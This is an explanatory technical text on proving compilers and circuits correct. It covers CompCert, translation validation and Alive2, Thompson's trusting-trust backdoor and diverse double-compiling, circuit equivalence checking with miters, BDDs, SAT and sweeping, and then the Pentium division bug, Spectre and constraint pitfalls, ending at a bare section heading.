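The most direct way to deal with compiler bugs is to prove that there are none. The first such proof dates from 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions, according to CompCert's *Context and motivations*. CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C. Xavier Leroy and others built it together with a proof of its correctness, and wrote both in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof people construct.

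In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy says the compiler has to preserve a program's observable behaviour. This consists of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

It would be too strict to require the source program and the machine code to have exactly the same possible behaviours. C lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression. A compiler may also remove a division by zero if the program never uses the result, and then the machine code works where the source would have gone wrong. So Leroy's theorem is weaker. Write S for the source program, C for the machine code and B for a behaviour:

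*For every S, C and B: if the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and S has behaviour B, and B is not "going wrong", then C also has behaviour B.*

If someone has proved that the source program meets a specification, the machine code meets it too. The theorem gives no guarantee about programs that go wrong. It also allows the compiler to reject a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy leaves it to ordinary testing to show that CompCert does compile programs in practice.

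The proof is manageable because the compiler works in 14 small passes, and if each pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain. The usual proof for a single pass compares the program before and after that pass. It defines when the states of the old and new programs match, then shows that whenever the old program takes a step, the new one can take one or more steps with the same inputs and outputs and reach a matching state again.

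Before register allocation, for example, the program can use any number of temporary variables, but the processor has only a few registers. (FORTRAN had the same problem with the 704's three index registers.) Two variables can share a register as long as the program never needs both values at once. The states therefore match if every variable whose value the program may still use has that value in its assigned place, even if other values have been overwritten.

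The CompCert development came to 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. Of those lines, 14 percent describe the compiler and 76 percent are proof. In a small set of tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran on average 12 percent slower than those compiled with GCC at its second optimisation level, far less than the factor of two that had worried Backus.

A proof also has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For CompCert, Leroy lists the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, the parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq text into a running program, and Coq itself. He considers the definitions the most delicate part, because only expert review and testing can show that they agree with the C standard and with what programmers expect. The definitions also include decisions, such as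 giving signed overflow in C a fixed result, which means the compiler may not delete the programmer's overflow check.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith and found six bugs that produced wrong code in its front end, which the proof did not cover. They also found that CompCert's definition of the PowerPC processor didn't limit a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could generate an instruction that didn't exist, though the assembler caught the error. Leroy had said that the proof left out the parts where these bugs were found, and he later extended it to cover more of the front end. By early 2011 the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. The proof did what it was supposed to do in CompCert's optimiser, where Csmith could find no bugs, while it found bugs in the optimisers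 of all the other compilers.

### Checking each translation

Few compilers can be proved correct the way CompCert was. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases* that the underlying algorithms of an existing compiler such as GCC or LLVM are too hard to recover from the "enormous mess" of low-level code. Developers can either write a new compiler designed for proof or keep the old one and accept a weaker check.

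*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed a check of this kind. After every run of the compiler, a separate tool compares the source with the output, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is always right. If the source and output correspond, the tool writes a proof, which a much simpler program checks. If they don't, the tool produces a counterexample, a concrete case in which the two behave differently.

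Pnueli and colleagues applied this to a compiler that translated Signal, a language for control systems, into C. One step of a Signal program becomes a sequence of C statements, so the tool can't compare the two programs line by line. It compares them once per cycle, when the C program has finished the equivalent of one step.

Their main argument for the method was that it leaves developers free to keep changing the compiler. Any change to a proved compiler means redoing the proof, which tends to "freeze" the compiler's design, whereas a validator checks only the compiler's input and output.

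Leroy shows that validating each output can give as strong a guarantee as proving the compiler correct, provided that the validator is itself proved correct and the compiler rejects any output the validator doesn't approve. CompCert does this for part of register allocation, where the method of choosing registers is hard to reason about but the result is easy to check. An unproved program chooses the registers, and a small proved one checks that no two conflicting variables share a register.

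LLVM is a more demanding case, with about 2.6 million lines of C++ and hundreds of active contributors. The tool Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares each function in LLVM's intermediate code before and after an optimisation. It translates both versions into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. The solver looks for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not. If there is none, the new version is a refinement of the old.

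Refinement differs from equivalence because compilers often change a program's meaning in ways that the rules allow, as Lopes and Regehr point out in *Alive2 Part 1*. If the customer's sentence about the 4-bit adder had explicitly left overflow open, the wrapping and saturating adders would both be refinements of it, although they aren't equivalent to each other.

One of the bugs Alive2 found involves this sort of overflow. LLVM had code that added four 8-bit numbers in order, a + b + c + d, with each addition marked "no signed wrap". To save time, the optimiser computed a + c and b + d in parallel and then added the results, but it kept the marks. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the running total in the original code stays within the permitted range of −128 to 127. But a + c is 200, which overflows, so the new version is allowed to give any answer. The developers fixed the bug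 by removing the marks from the new additions.

Alive2 found this and many other bugs by running on LLVM's own test suite. Those tests almost always pass, but they compare the text of the optimised code with what a developer expected, which could also be wrong. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, of which 28 had been fixed by the time they published.

Some of the disagreements came from LLVM's manual rather than from coding errors. The manual was vague about how one common instruction should treat poison values, which are results that a program can't rely on. It had at least five reasonable interpretations, and different parts of the compiler used different ones, so the compiler could produce wrong code even if each part was correct under its own interpretation. The team had to explain the options to LLVM's developers, get them to agree on one, and then help correct both the manual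 and the compiler. In all, the team's work led to eight changes to the manual.

Alive2 doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that Leroy describes. Its designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since developers soon ignore a tool that raises many, so it lets through whatever it can't analyse. For example, it follows loops only for a limited number of rounds. It caught 29 of 36 known bugs in a trial. The team also ran it while compiling SQLite, a widely used database program. After more than six hours on an eight-core machine, it had confirmed about a fifth of the roughly 12,200 function pairs in which the optimiser had changed something. It flagged 38 as wrong, and most of the rest used features it didn't support or took too long. The solver is also part of the trusted base, and the team found six bugs in it that could cause wrong answers.

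Even so, checking each output is useful beyond compilers because the validator doesn't depend on how the translator works. It would work just as well if the translator were an AI model rewriting an existing program. But the comparison only makes sense if both versions have a precise meaning, which a customer's request in English usually lacks. LLVM's intermediate code mostly has one, and the Alive2 team had to help define the rest.

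### The compiler's own compiler

All these methods start from a source text that people can read. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could be compromised even when its source text was clean. His example used the Unix C compiler.

That compiler is itself a C program, so an earlier version of the compiler has to translate it. Thompson first added code that recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the compiled result. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, whenever someone used the installed compiler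 to compile its own clean source, the new compiler contained both pieces too.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code would help, and that the same trick would be even harder to detect at lower levels, such as the processor's microcode. A proved compiler is vulnerable too, because CompCert's developers use an ordinary compiler to turn their proved text into a runnable program. This is one reason that step is on Leroy's list.

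David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in full in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It needs a second, independent compiler. A tester first uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program will contain different instructions from the suspect compiler, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave the same way. The tester then uses this new program to compile the same source again. The final result should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source, unless the suspect compiler inserts hidden code.

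The method works only if compilation is repeatable, so even a time stamp in the output can spoil the comparison. The second compiler can be slow and have some flaws, but it must not contain the same hidden code. That condition is much easier to meet than writing everything oneself, as Thompson's conclusion would require. A match also makes reading the compiler's source worthwhile again, because the program people run corresponds to it. If someone has put a back door in the source, both compilers will translate it faithfully and the results will still match.

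## How does equivalence checking prove that two circuits behave the same?

Chip designers use equivalence checking to prove that a piece of RTL and the netlist a tool made from it behave the same. They can't compare the two bit for bit, as Wheeler's test does with files, because the two look nothing alike, and the netlist changes again whenever a tool makes it smaller or faster. Translation validation does the same job for compilers. IBM had equivalence checking in production by 1982, sixteen years before Pnueli and colleagues named translation validation.

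### Joining two circuits into one

Combinational circuits are the easiest to compare. They contain gates but no registers, so their outputs depend only on their current inputs. Two combinational circuits f and g are equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every complete set of input values x.

The carry in the 4-bit adder is a small example. A full adder that receives the digits a and b and the carry c must output a carry of 1 whenever at least two of the three are 1. Logic designers write ab for "a and b" and a + b for "a or b", while a XOR b is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. An engineer could write the carry as ab + c(a XOR b). A synthesis tool might replace the XOR with an OR, which takes fewer transistors, giving ab + c(a + b). The two expressions always produce the same carry, because XOR and OR differ only when a and b are both 1, and then ab makes the carry 1 anyway.

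Now suppose that a faulty tool also drops the term ab and leaves only c(a + b).

| a | b | c | ab + c(a XOR b) | ab + c(a + b) | c(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty formula is right in seven rows out of eight, so a few quick tests could easily miss the mistake.

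A checker looks for an input that makes the two circuits disagree by building a miter, a construction from a 1993 paper by Daniel Brand of IBM. The miter feeds the same inputs to both circuits and connects each pair of corresponding outputs to an XOR gate, which gives 1 if they differ. If there are several pairs, an OR gate combines the results into a single output. The two circuits are equivalent exactly when that output can never be 1.

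The miter outputs 0 in all eight rows when it compares the two correct formulas. When it compares a correct formula with the faulty one, it outputs 1 for a = b = 1 and c = 0. Those values are the counterexample, and an engineer can simulate the circuits with them to see where they start to differ.

### Why a checker can't try every input

A circuit with n input wires has 2ⁿ possible inputs. The 4-bit adder has eight input wires and 256 possible inputs, which a computer can check instantly. A 32-bit adder has 64 input wires and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to check at a billion per second.

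No known method avoids this growth for every circuit, because the problem is coNP-complete. A counterexample makes it easy to confirm that two circuits differ, but there may be no short proof that no counterexample exists. Most computer scientists expect any method to take exponential time on some circuits. Liu and Young, in *Simulation-based Parallel Sweeping* (2025), add that a checker must give an exact answer, whereas many other design tools can give an approximate one. A chip layout is still usable if some wires are a little longer than necessary, but a circuit that computes a carry correctly only seven times out of eight is useless.

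Practical checkers therefore exploit regularities that real circuits tend to have, and accept that they will sometimes run out of time.

### Cases, diagrams and solvers

The oldest of the methods still in use is Shannon expansion, which splits a problem on the value of one input. Any function f of a and other inputs can be written as

f = a·f₁ + (NOT a)·f₀

where f₁ is what remains of f when a is 1, and f₀ is what remains when a is 0. Two functions are equal if both of these remainders are equal. When a is 0, both correct carry formulas shrink to bc, so they match at once. When a is 1, the XOR version becomes b + c(NOT b) and the OR version becomes b + c. These still look different, so the checker splits again on b. Both give 1 if b is 1, and both give c if b is 0. The checker has needed three cases instead of eight, but on a large circuit the number of cases can still explode.

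A binary decision diagram stores the result of such splitting as a graph. It tests the inputs in a fixed order, leaves out tests that make no difference, and keeps only one copy of any repeated part. With the order a, b, c, the diagram for the carry tests a and then b. If they are equal, the carry has their value, and if they differ, it equals c. For a given order, each function has exactly one diagram, so the two correct formulas produce the same graph and the faulty one produces a different one.

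Comparing finished diagrams takes almost no time, but building them can take a lot of memory. *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) describes this as one extreme of a trade-off between compact representation and easy reasoning. A diagram's size can depend heavily on the order of the inputs. The diagram for a circuit that adds two numbers, A and B, stays small if the order alternates between their digits, but grows exponentially if all of A's digits come before B's. The diagram for a multiplier grows exponentially whatever the order.

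Memory is the main reason why most checkers moved on to SAT solvers. "SAT" is short for satisfiability, and these programs look for values that satisfy a formula, as Alive2's solver does. The checker first describes each gate in the miter with short conditions called clauses. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output d, there are three:

- if d is 1, then a is 1;
- if d is 1, then b is 1;
- if a and b are both 1, then d is 1.

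The checker then adds the condition that the miter's output is 1. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, they form a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent. The solver tries some values and works out what follows from them. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds which of those values caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination.

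A bug in the solver could hide a real difference, so modern solvers can write out a proof for a simpler program to check. In *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) had their solver, Kissat, write proofs for one set of miters. Kissat reported 335 pairs of circuits as equivalent, and the checker confirmed 331 of the proofs within its limits.

SAT solvers can be slow, though, even when the two circuits are identical. In a demonstration by Biere and colleagues, the solver Kissat took 107 seconds to prove that a circuit was equivalent to an exact copy of itself, with two newer techniques switched off. The match would have been obvious from drawings of the circuits, but Kissat had only a list of 97,516 clauses, which doesn't directly show their structure. Biere recalls that the computer scientist Donald Knuth called this problem "a dead body in the cellar". With both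 techniques on, Kissat needed 0.02 seconds. One of them recognises identical gates, and the other is a version of sweeping.

### Sweeping from the inputs to the outputs

Sweeping proves a large equivalence through many small ones. The checker looks for pairs of wires inside the two circuits that always carry the same value as each other, and merges each pair into one wire. It starts near the inputs, and each merge makes the equivalences further along easier to prove.

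Kuehlmann and colleagues' program first rewrites both circuits using only AND gates and inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Before adding an AND gate, it checks whether one with the same inputs already exists and reuses it if so. By the time the main proof starts, the program has only one copy of any parts the two circuits have in common.

The checker then simulates the miter on random inputs. Two wires that ever have different values can't be equivalent, so the checker considers only pairs that have had the same value every time. (It also considers pairs that have always had opposite values, since an inverter makes them match.) For each remaining pair, it uses a SAT solver to determine whether the two can differ. If they can't, the checker merges them. If they can, it simulates the miter on the solver's counterexample, which often rules out other pairs too.

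In *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2006), Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues simulated each counterexample along with inputs that differed from it in a single bit. On circuits with many near-matches, the extra inputs roughly halved the number of pairs the solver had to tell apart. They could only speculate about why this worked.

Suppose two 32-bit adders are the same except that one uses the XOR formula for its carries and the other uses the OR formula. The checker first proves that the carries out of the rightmost column match, and merges them. The carry out of the next column then depends on just three wires, the column's two digits and the merged carry, so there are eight cases to check. The same is true of every later column. With sweeping, the checker therefore needs at most 32 × 8 = 256 cases instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

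The merged carries in this example serve as cut points, where the checker ignores the logic that produces a value and treats the value as a new input. Biere and colleagues trace sweeping to a 1997 paper by Andreas Kuehlmann and Florian Krohm, who used decision diagrams for the small proofs. Later checkers mostly use SAT solvers instead.

Mishchenko and colleagues also let their checker simplify the miter with the methods of a synthesis tool. For example, (ab)c and a(bc) are the same function, and a simple rewriting rule can merge them without search. A single quick pass of such rewriting solved one industrial problem that their checker hadn't solved in hours. Using synthesis methods to check synthesis is somewhat risky, since the checker and the synthesis tool could share a mistake. The team therefore confirmed its positive results with outside SAT solvers wherever it could.

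### Differences that can't occur

Cutting a circuit also discards information. Suppose both circuits contain the wires x = ab and y = a + b, and the checker has matched these wires and cut both circuits there. One circuit then computes x XOR y, and the other computes (NOT x)y.

| x | y | x XOR y | (NOT x)y | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
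| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

If x and y could take any values, the circuits would differ at x = 1, y = 0. But x is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and then y is also 1. Both circuits compute a XOR b, so they are equivalent. Engineers call the reported difference a false negative, because the proof failed even though the claim is true.

A proof that uses cut points is sound, because two circuits that agree for all values at the cut also agree for the values that actually occur there. A mismatch, however, may involve values that no real input can produce, so the checker must rule this out before reporting that the circuits differ.

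The most direct way to find out is to bring back some of the logic behind the cut. Here the checker would put ab and a + b back in place of x and y, and the difference would disappear. On a large circuit this can bring back the original problem, so the choice of cut is a compromise. A cut close to the wires being compared keeps the proof small but makes false negatives more likely. Reda and Salem, in *Combinational Equivalence Checking using Boolean Satisfiability and Binary Decision Diagrams* (2001), report that Kuehlmann and Krohm tried several cuts for the same wire, since one may succeed where another fails. Liu and Young also try several cuts, each of at most eight wires, so no comparison involves more than 256 cases.

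### Registers and the passage of time

Because a chip has registers, its outputs can depend on everything that has happened since it was switched on. Comparing outputs for a single set of inputs is therefore not enough to prove that two circuits behave the same.

Synthesis tools usually keep the registers and change only the logic between them. A checker can then pair each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, often by name, and cut both circuits there. The registers' current values become extra inputs to the miter, and their next values become extra outputs. A single combinational check can prove that if paired registers hold equal values, the circuits give equal outputs and the registers are still equal after the next tick. If the registers also start out equal, the two designs behave the same for runs of any length.

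Registers can cause false negatives too. A counter that goes from 0 to 9 and starts again needs a 4-bit register, which could also hold 10 to 15. If a synthesis tool has the information that these values never occur, it can generate logic that handles them in any way. A checker without that information will then report a difference, even though the circuits behave the same in use.

Register matching fails if a tool moves the registers. Suppose two registers, a and b, feed an AND gate. A tool can compute the AND first and store the result in a single register, c. This is called retiming, and it can save registers or shorten the slowest path between them. The two designs still give the same outputs, but c has no counterpart in the original. To compare them, the checker has to analyze whole sequences of inputs, which is called sequential equivalence checking.

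Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, prove such cases with an inductive invariant, a statement that links the stored values of the two designs. In this example the statement is c = ab. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It is true when the designs start.
2. If it is true at one clock tick, it is true at the next, whatever the inputs.
3. Whenever it is true, the two designs give the same outputs.

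Checking a proposed invariant is about as hard as checking combinational equivalence. Finding one can be much harder, and the general problem of sequential equivalence is PSPACE-complete, which most experts believe is harder than coNP-complete. If a tool has only retimed a circuit, a checker can work out how the registers moved by comparing the two versions, but even light optimisation afterwards can destroy the pattern the checker needs.

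Seufert and Scholl guess useful equalities from simulation, then use a general proof method to confirm or discard them and add what is missing. Their checker solved every benchmark that involved only retiming, using one processor thread. rIC3, which won two recent competitions for hardware proof tools, used 16 threads and still failed on many of them. On one circuit that both solved, rIC3 took 1,299 seconds of processor time and their checker took 1.2. When circuits were optimised further after retiming, their checker failed on a few. The equivalence checker in ABC, a widely used open-source tool from Berkeley, also failed on one of these.

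Seufert and Scholl write that the difficulty of checking such changes holds back aggressive optimisation. A synthesis tool may be able to improve a circuit, but a design team has reason to reject the improvement if it can't confirm that the circuit still works.

### The first uses at IBM and Intel

IBM's first production checker was the Static Analysis System (SAS), which engineers used on the 3081 mainframe. According to Darringer and colleagues, it relied on Shannon expansion and let designers choose the cut points. This was sensible in 1982, because finding matching wires automatically was still difficult and the designers knew where their gates should agree with the higher-level description.

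SAS also let IBM simulate a compact higher-level model instead of the gates, which were much slower and more expensive to simulate. Once SAS had proved that the gates matched the model, every test of the model also counted as a test of the gates. IBM could therefore skip functional verification of the gates on the 3081 and on a later mainframe, the ES/9000. Any error in the model would also be present in the gates.

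IBM's later processors needed a different checker because their transistors were designed by hand. Verity, which dates from 1994, worked out what logic a group of transistors performed and then compared it with the RTL. It inserted cut points automatically and had methods for removing the false negatives they caused. It also had several proof engines, suited to different degrees of structural difference between the two designs.

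Verity could check custom circuits that work only for certain inputs. A designer might save transistors by relying on two wires never being 1 at the same time. Verity would assume this when it checked the circuit, and then require a proof that the block supplying those wires never set both to 1.

Intel had a similar problem with the Pentium's hand-drawn datapath. The 286 team had compared schematics with RTL by simulation, which took a lot of computing time, and Gelsinger and colleagues recall that gaps in the tests let bugs through.

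Gadi Singer, who managed the Pentium's design tools and co-wrote that account, combined two existing Intel programs. One extracted logical expressions from the schematics and wrote them in iHDL. The other, synthesis software developed with Berkeley, could put two logical descriptions into a standard form and compare them. Together they checked all the datapath logic between storage elements "without a single simulation cycle". Engineers no longer had to write tests for this, and the check took a fraction of the time. Intel later built separate tools for combinational and sequential equivalence, called SALT and PEPPER.

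### How well the methods work

Mishchenko and colleagues tested their checker, which combines sweeping and rewriting, on 18 miters made from public circuits. It solved each in less than 94 seconds on a laptop, while an ordinary SAT solver failed to finish 14 of them in half an hour. The comparison somewhat favors the new checker, because the team had sized each problem to take about a minute to solve, apparently with that checker. The new checker also solved all 16 problems from industry in under two minutes each, while the SAT solver timed out on ten. The SAT solver was faster on five of the other six, because sweeping takes time and some problems don't need it.

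Biere and colleagues took circuits from two hardware verification competitions and optimised each one with ABC. They then used several checkers to compare each optimised circuit with the original, with a time limit of 5,000 seconds.

| Checker | 2012 circuits solved, out of 341 | 2020 circuits solved, out of 324 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 335 | 320 |
| Kissat with both newer techniques | 336 | 309 |
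| Kissat with neither | 330 | 298 |

Even the plain version of Kissat solved more than nine in ten cases, so the methods differ mostly on a small number of hard ones. ABC, which works directly on the circuits, did clearly better on the 2020 set. Kissat works only on clauses, but a separate program can check its proofs.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a newer approach, which automatically tailors SAT solvers to one kind of problem. In its equivalence-checking tests, the most successful solver again relied on sweeping. It solved three of four validation problems, while the baseline solved one and a solver tailored to a different proof format solved none. This suggests that sweeping is still a strong method, though four problems are too few to establish much.

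Liu and Young returned to trying every input, using a graphics processor (GPU), which can do thousands of simple calculations at once. Their program tests all inputs where there are few enough, uses small cuts elsewhere, and leaves whatever remains to ABC. On nine very large problems, the combination was on average 4.9 times as fast as ABC alone and had a similar average advantage over Conformal, a commercial checker from Cadence. The GPU program completed four of the nine without ABC.

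The most striking case was a circuit for computing logarithms. ABC hadn't finished after 122 days, while the GPU program took 1.4 days. But Conformal also took about 1.4 days, so the problem was easier than the ABC result suggests. The team had made the large circuit by doubling a small one ten times, which gives 1,024 separate copies with 32 inputs each. Each copy has about 4.3 billion input combinations, few enough for a GPU to check. On another circuit, Conformal was about 30 times as fast as the GPU program combined with ABC. Commercial checkers probably contain several engines, and Liu and Young suspect that one of them suited that circuit.

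### Circuits that don't resemble each other

Nearly all of these results come from comparing a circuit with an optimised version of itself. An optimiser leaves some parts of the circuit alone, and even where it rearranges gates, many of the values they compute stay the same. Sweeping relies on these shared values. Kuehlmann and colleagues note that a miter usually contains many identical pieces from the two designs. A checker can also simplify a lot because 30 to 50 percent of the gates that tools first generate from industrial RTL are redundant.

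Multipliers are hard to check without matching internal wires. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers means adding up 256 products of single binary digits, and there are many ways to do this. A Wallace multiplier sums them in a tree. A Booth multiplier first recodes one of the numbers so that there are fewer rows to add. The two reach the same answer through different intermediate values, so a checker finds few or no internal wires that match. Decision diagrams grow too large to help, and a SAT solver has to search an enormous number of combinations.

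Reda and Salem tested this on a standard 16-bit multiplier and an optimised version of it, without searching for internal matches. Neither a SAT solver nor decision diagrams alone got beyond the tenth of the 32 outputs. They then combined the two, using decision diagrams to describe the logic near the inputs so that the SAT solver could exclude combinations of values that could never occur at the cut. The combined method proved all 32 outputs equivalent in 43 minutes on a workstation of the time.

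Internal matches can make the same kind of problem almost easy. One of Liu and Young's nine problems had 1,024 copies of a 64-bit multiplier, each paired with its optimised version. ABC, which uses internal matches, solved it in 2,371 seconds, or about 2.3 seconds per multiplier. Computers had become much faster since 2001, but these multipliers were also far larger than Reda and Salem's.

If two multipliers don't resemble each other, a checker can sometimes compare the one being verified with a more similar multiplier instead. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes a program that infers which design an optimised multiplier started from, then picks a template with the same structure from a library of multipliers already proved correct. The similarity makes it feasible to prove that the two are equivalent, and since the template is correct, the optimised multiplier must be too.

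Another approach is to avoid breaking numbers into bits. If both circuits multiply the same two numbers, the products must be equal, and a checker can establish this without looking inside either multiplier. *FORWORD* (2025) applies sweeping to whole numbers in this way. When comparing two circuits for AES encryption, it merged about half of the nodes, after which equivalence was trivial to prove. In a comparison that involved multiplication and division, it merged relatively few nodes, but these were the important ones. A general solver on the same problem had to break the arithmetic into bits and became much slower.

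*FORWORD* also includes tests that don't compare two versions of a circuit. One checked a processor's handling of ADDI, an instruction that adds a constant to a number, against a specification of what ADDI should do. The processor and the specification had some related parts but fewer that the program could merge, and the speed-up was smaller.

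## What does an equivalence proof leave out, and how do chip teams fill the gap?

An equivalence proof shows that two descriptions of a circuit agree, but it does not show that the description the team trusts is correct. When a synthesis tool produced the faulty carry formula c(a + b), the checker caught the error at a = b = 1 and c = 0. If an engineer writes the same formula in the RTL, the tool builds gates that compute it, and the checker correctly reports that they match. If someone then repaired the gates but not the RTL, the check would fail.

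In the 4-bit adder, the carry into the rightmost column is 0, so with this formula all the other carries are 0 too. The circuit still adds 1 and 2 correctly, but it gives 2 for 5 + 7. It is wrong for 148 of the 256 input pairs, even if results that wrap on overflow count as right. A few simple tests would expose a mistake like this, but some mistakes in real designs are far harder to find.

### The Pentium division bug

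In October 1994, the number theorist Thomas Nicely found that three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, while his older computers got it right. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* gives an easier test that can be run in a spreadsheet. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying by 3,145,727 should return the original number, but a Pentium returned 4,195,579.

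The 486 computed one bit of a quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium computed two, using a method called SRT division. At each step, the circuit looks up the next digit of the quotient in a table, subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies the result by 4. The digits range from −2 to 2, so if one is slightly too large, the next can be negative to correct it.

This tolerance has a limit. The remainder p divided by the divisor d must stay between −8/3 and 8/3. Each subtraction must therefore leave between −2/3 and 2/3 of the divisor, because the result is multiplied by 4 before the next step. If p/d is 2.5, choosing the digit 2 leaves 0.5, so the next step starts from 2. Choosing 0 would leave 2.5, so the next step would start from 10, and no later digit could correct the error.

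Five of the 2,048 cells in the Pentium's table contained 0 instead of 2. A division reached one of them only after an unlikely run of carries, so about one random division in nine billion went wrong.

Intel said that a script had left out five entries when it loaded the table into a programmable logic array, a compact grid of transistors. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff gives a different explanation. He read the transistors of a faulty chip under a microscope, reconstructed the table and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He traces the gaps to a mathematical mistake. The circuit looked up its digits using a truncated remainder, so it could land one cell too low. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8, but they also lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed in place. Shirriff suspects that the "script" was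 a program that generated the table and used the wrong boundary.

A full comparison of the RTL with the gates would have caught the bug if the RTL had the right table and a script damaged only the copy in the PLA. But if one program supplied both copies, they would have matched. Gelsinger and colleagues report that on the 286, Intel loaded the same PLA codes into the RTL and the layout. If the Pentium team did this too, and Shirriff is right about the boundary, the comparison would have passed. Intel did prove the Pentium's datapath schematics equivalent to their RTL, and the bug still reached customers. That fits Shirriff's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the check may not have covered the PLA.

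The team could have found the mistake by checking the table against the arithmetic. For each cell, an engineer can work out which remainders and divisors lead to it, and whether the digit in it keeps the next remainder within its limits. Nobody disputed what division should do, and a published standard required results accurate to the last bit. After the bug, Intel began working with academic researchers to formally verify its floating-point arithmetic.

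People disagreed about how much the bug mattered. Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years, assuming 1,000 independent divisions a day. IBM, which sold a competing processor, assumed 4.2 million divisions a day on numbers more likely to trigger the bug, and calculated one error every 24 days. Gwennap thought IBM's reasoning was plainly wrong, because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions. Nicely may be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use. Intel still agreed to replace everyone's chip, at a cost of $475 million.

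### Right answers that leak secrets

The Pentium broke a rule that everyone had agreed on. But Spectre, a group of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, worked on processors that computed the right results.

Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading the item there. Waiting for the result of the check takes time, so a modern processor predicts the result from earlier ones and carries on. An attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then supplies a position beyond the end of the list, where a secret is stored. The processor reads the secret and uses it to calculate the address of its next read. When the check fails, the processor discards the results of both reads, and the program continues as if neither had happened. But the data from the second read is still in the cache, a small, fast memory.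 The attacker times reads from various addresses, and the fast one reveals the secret because its address was calculated from it.

An instruction-set specification defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. RISC-V's definition of ADD, for example, fixes the bits of the sum but not how long the addition takes. A processor vulnerable to Spectre could therefore meet its specification. An equivalence proof would succeed because the gates leak the same way the RTL does. A proof that the RTL follows the instruction set would also succeed, because the specification doesn't limit what timing can reveal.

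Once people know about such a leak, they can write a requirement against it. Researchers at Stanford list SynthLC, which checks RTL against "side-channel leakage contracts", alongside their tools for functional requirements. A leakage contract describes what an observer may learn from effects such as timing. Like any specification, it covers only the effects its writers thought to include.

### Assumptions that hide a wrong circuit

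An equivalence proof can also pass when the gates are wrong and the RTL is right. A checker that cuts circuits at their registers may report differences for stored values that never occur. Engineers suppress these false alarms with constraints that limit which values the checker considers, but a wrong constraint can hide a real error.

In *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking*, Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues describe how this can happen, with a small example based on their work at the chip maker AMD. A 4-bit register B always has exactly one bit set to 1. The RTL copies B to the output in those four cases and outputs 1111 in any other. Since the other cases never occur, a designer can save gates by copying B every time.

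| B | RTL output | Correct gates: copy B | Wrong gates: invert B | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 0010 | 0010 | 1101 | Yes |
| 1011 | 1111 | 1011 | 0100 | No |
| 0000 | 1111 | 0000 | 1111 | No |

Without a constraint, the checker rejects the correct gates because of values such as 1011, but it accepts them once the designer adds the constraint that exactly one bit of B is 1. If the designer instead builds the inverting gates and mistakenly writes the constraint that B is 0000, the checker checks only that value. Both circuits output 1111 for 0000, so it reports that they are equivalent, although the gates are wrong for every value B can have.

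AMD's designers added constraints only when needed to remove a false alarm. They then had to prove most of the constraints with a model checker, a tool that determines whether a statement about a design can ever be false. A small block may lack the surrounding logic that makes its constraint true, while a whole processor is too big to analyse, so AMD required the proofs at a level in between.

The model checker also needs a starting state, which AMD took from a simulation of the RTL. If the engineers took it from too late in the simulation, the proof could miss states that occur only early on. They could also have the model checker assume a constraint without proving it, and then only simulation tested that constraint.

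### A second description to compare with

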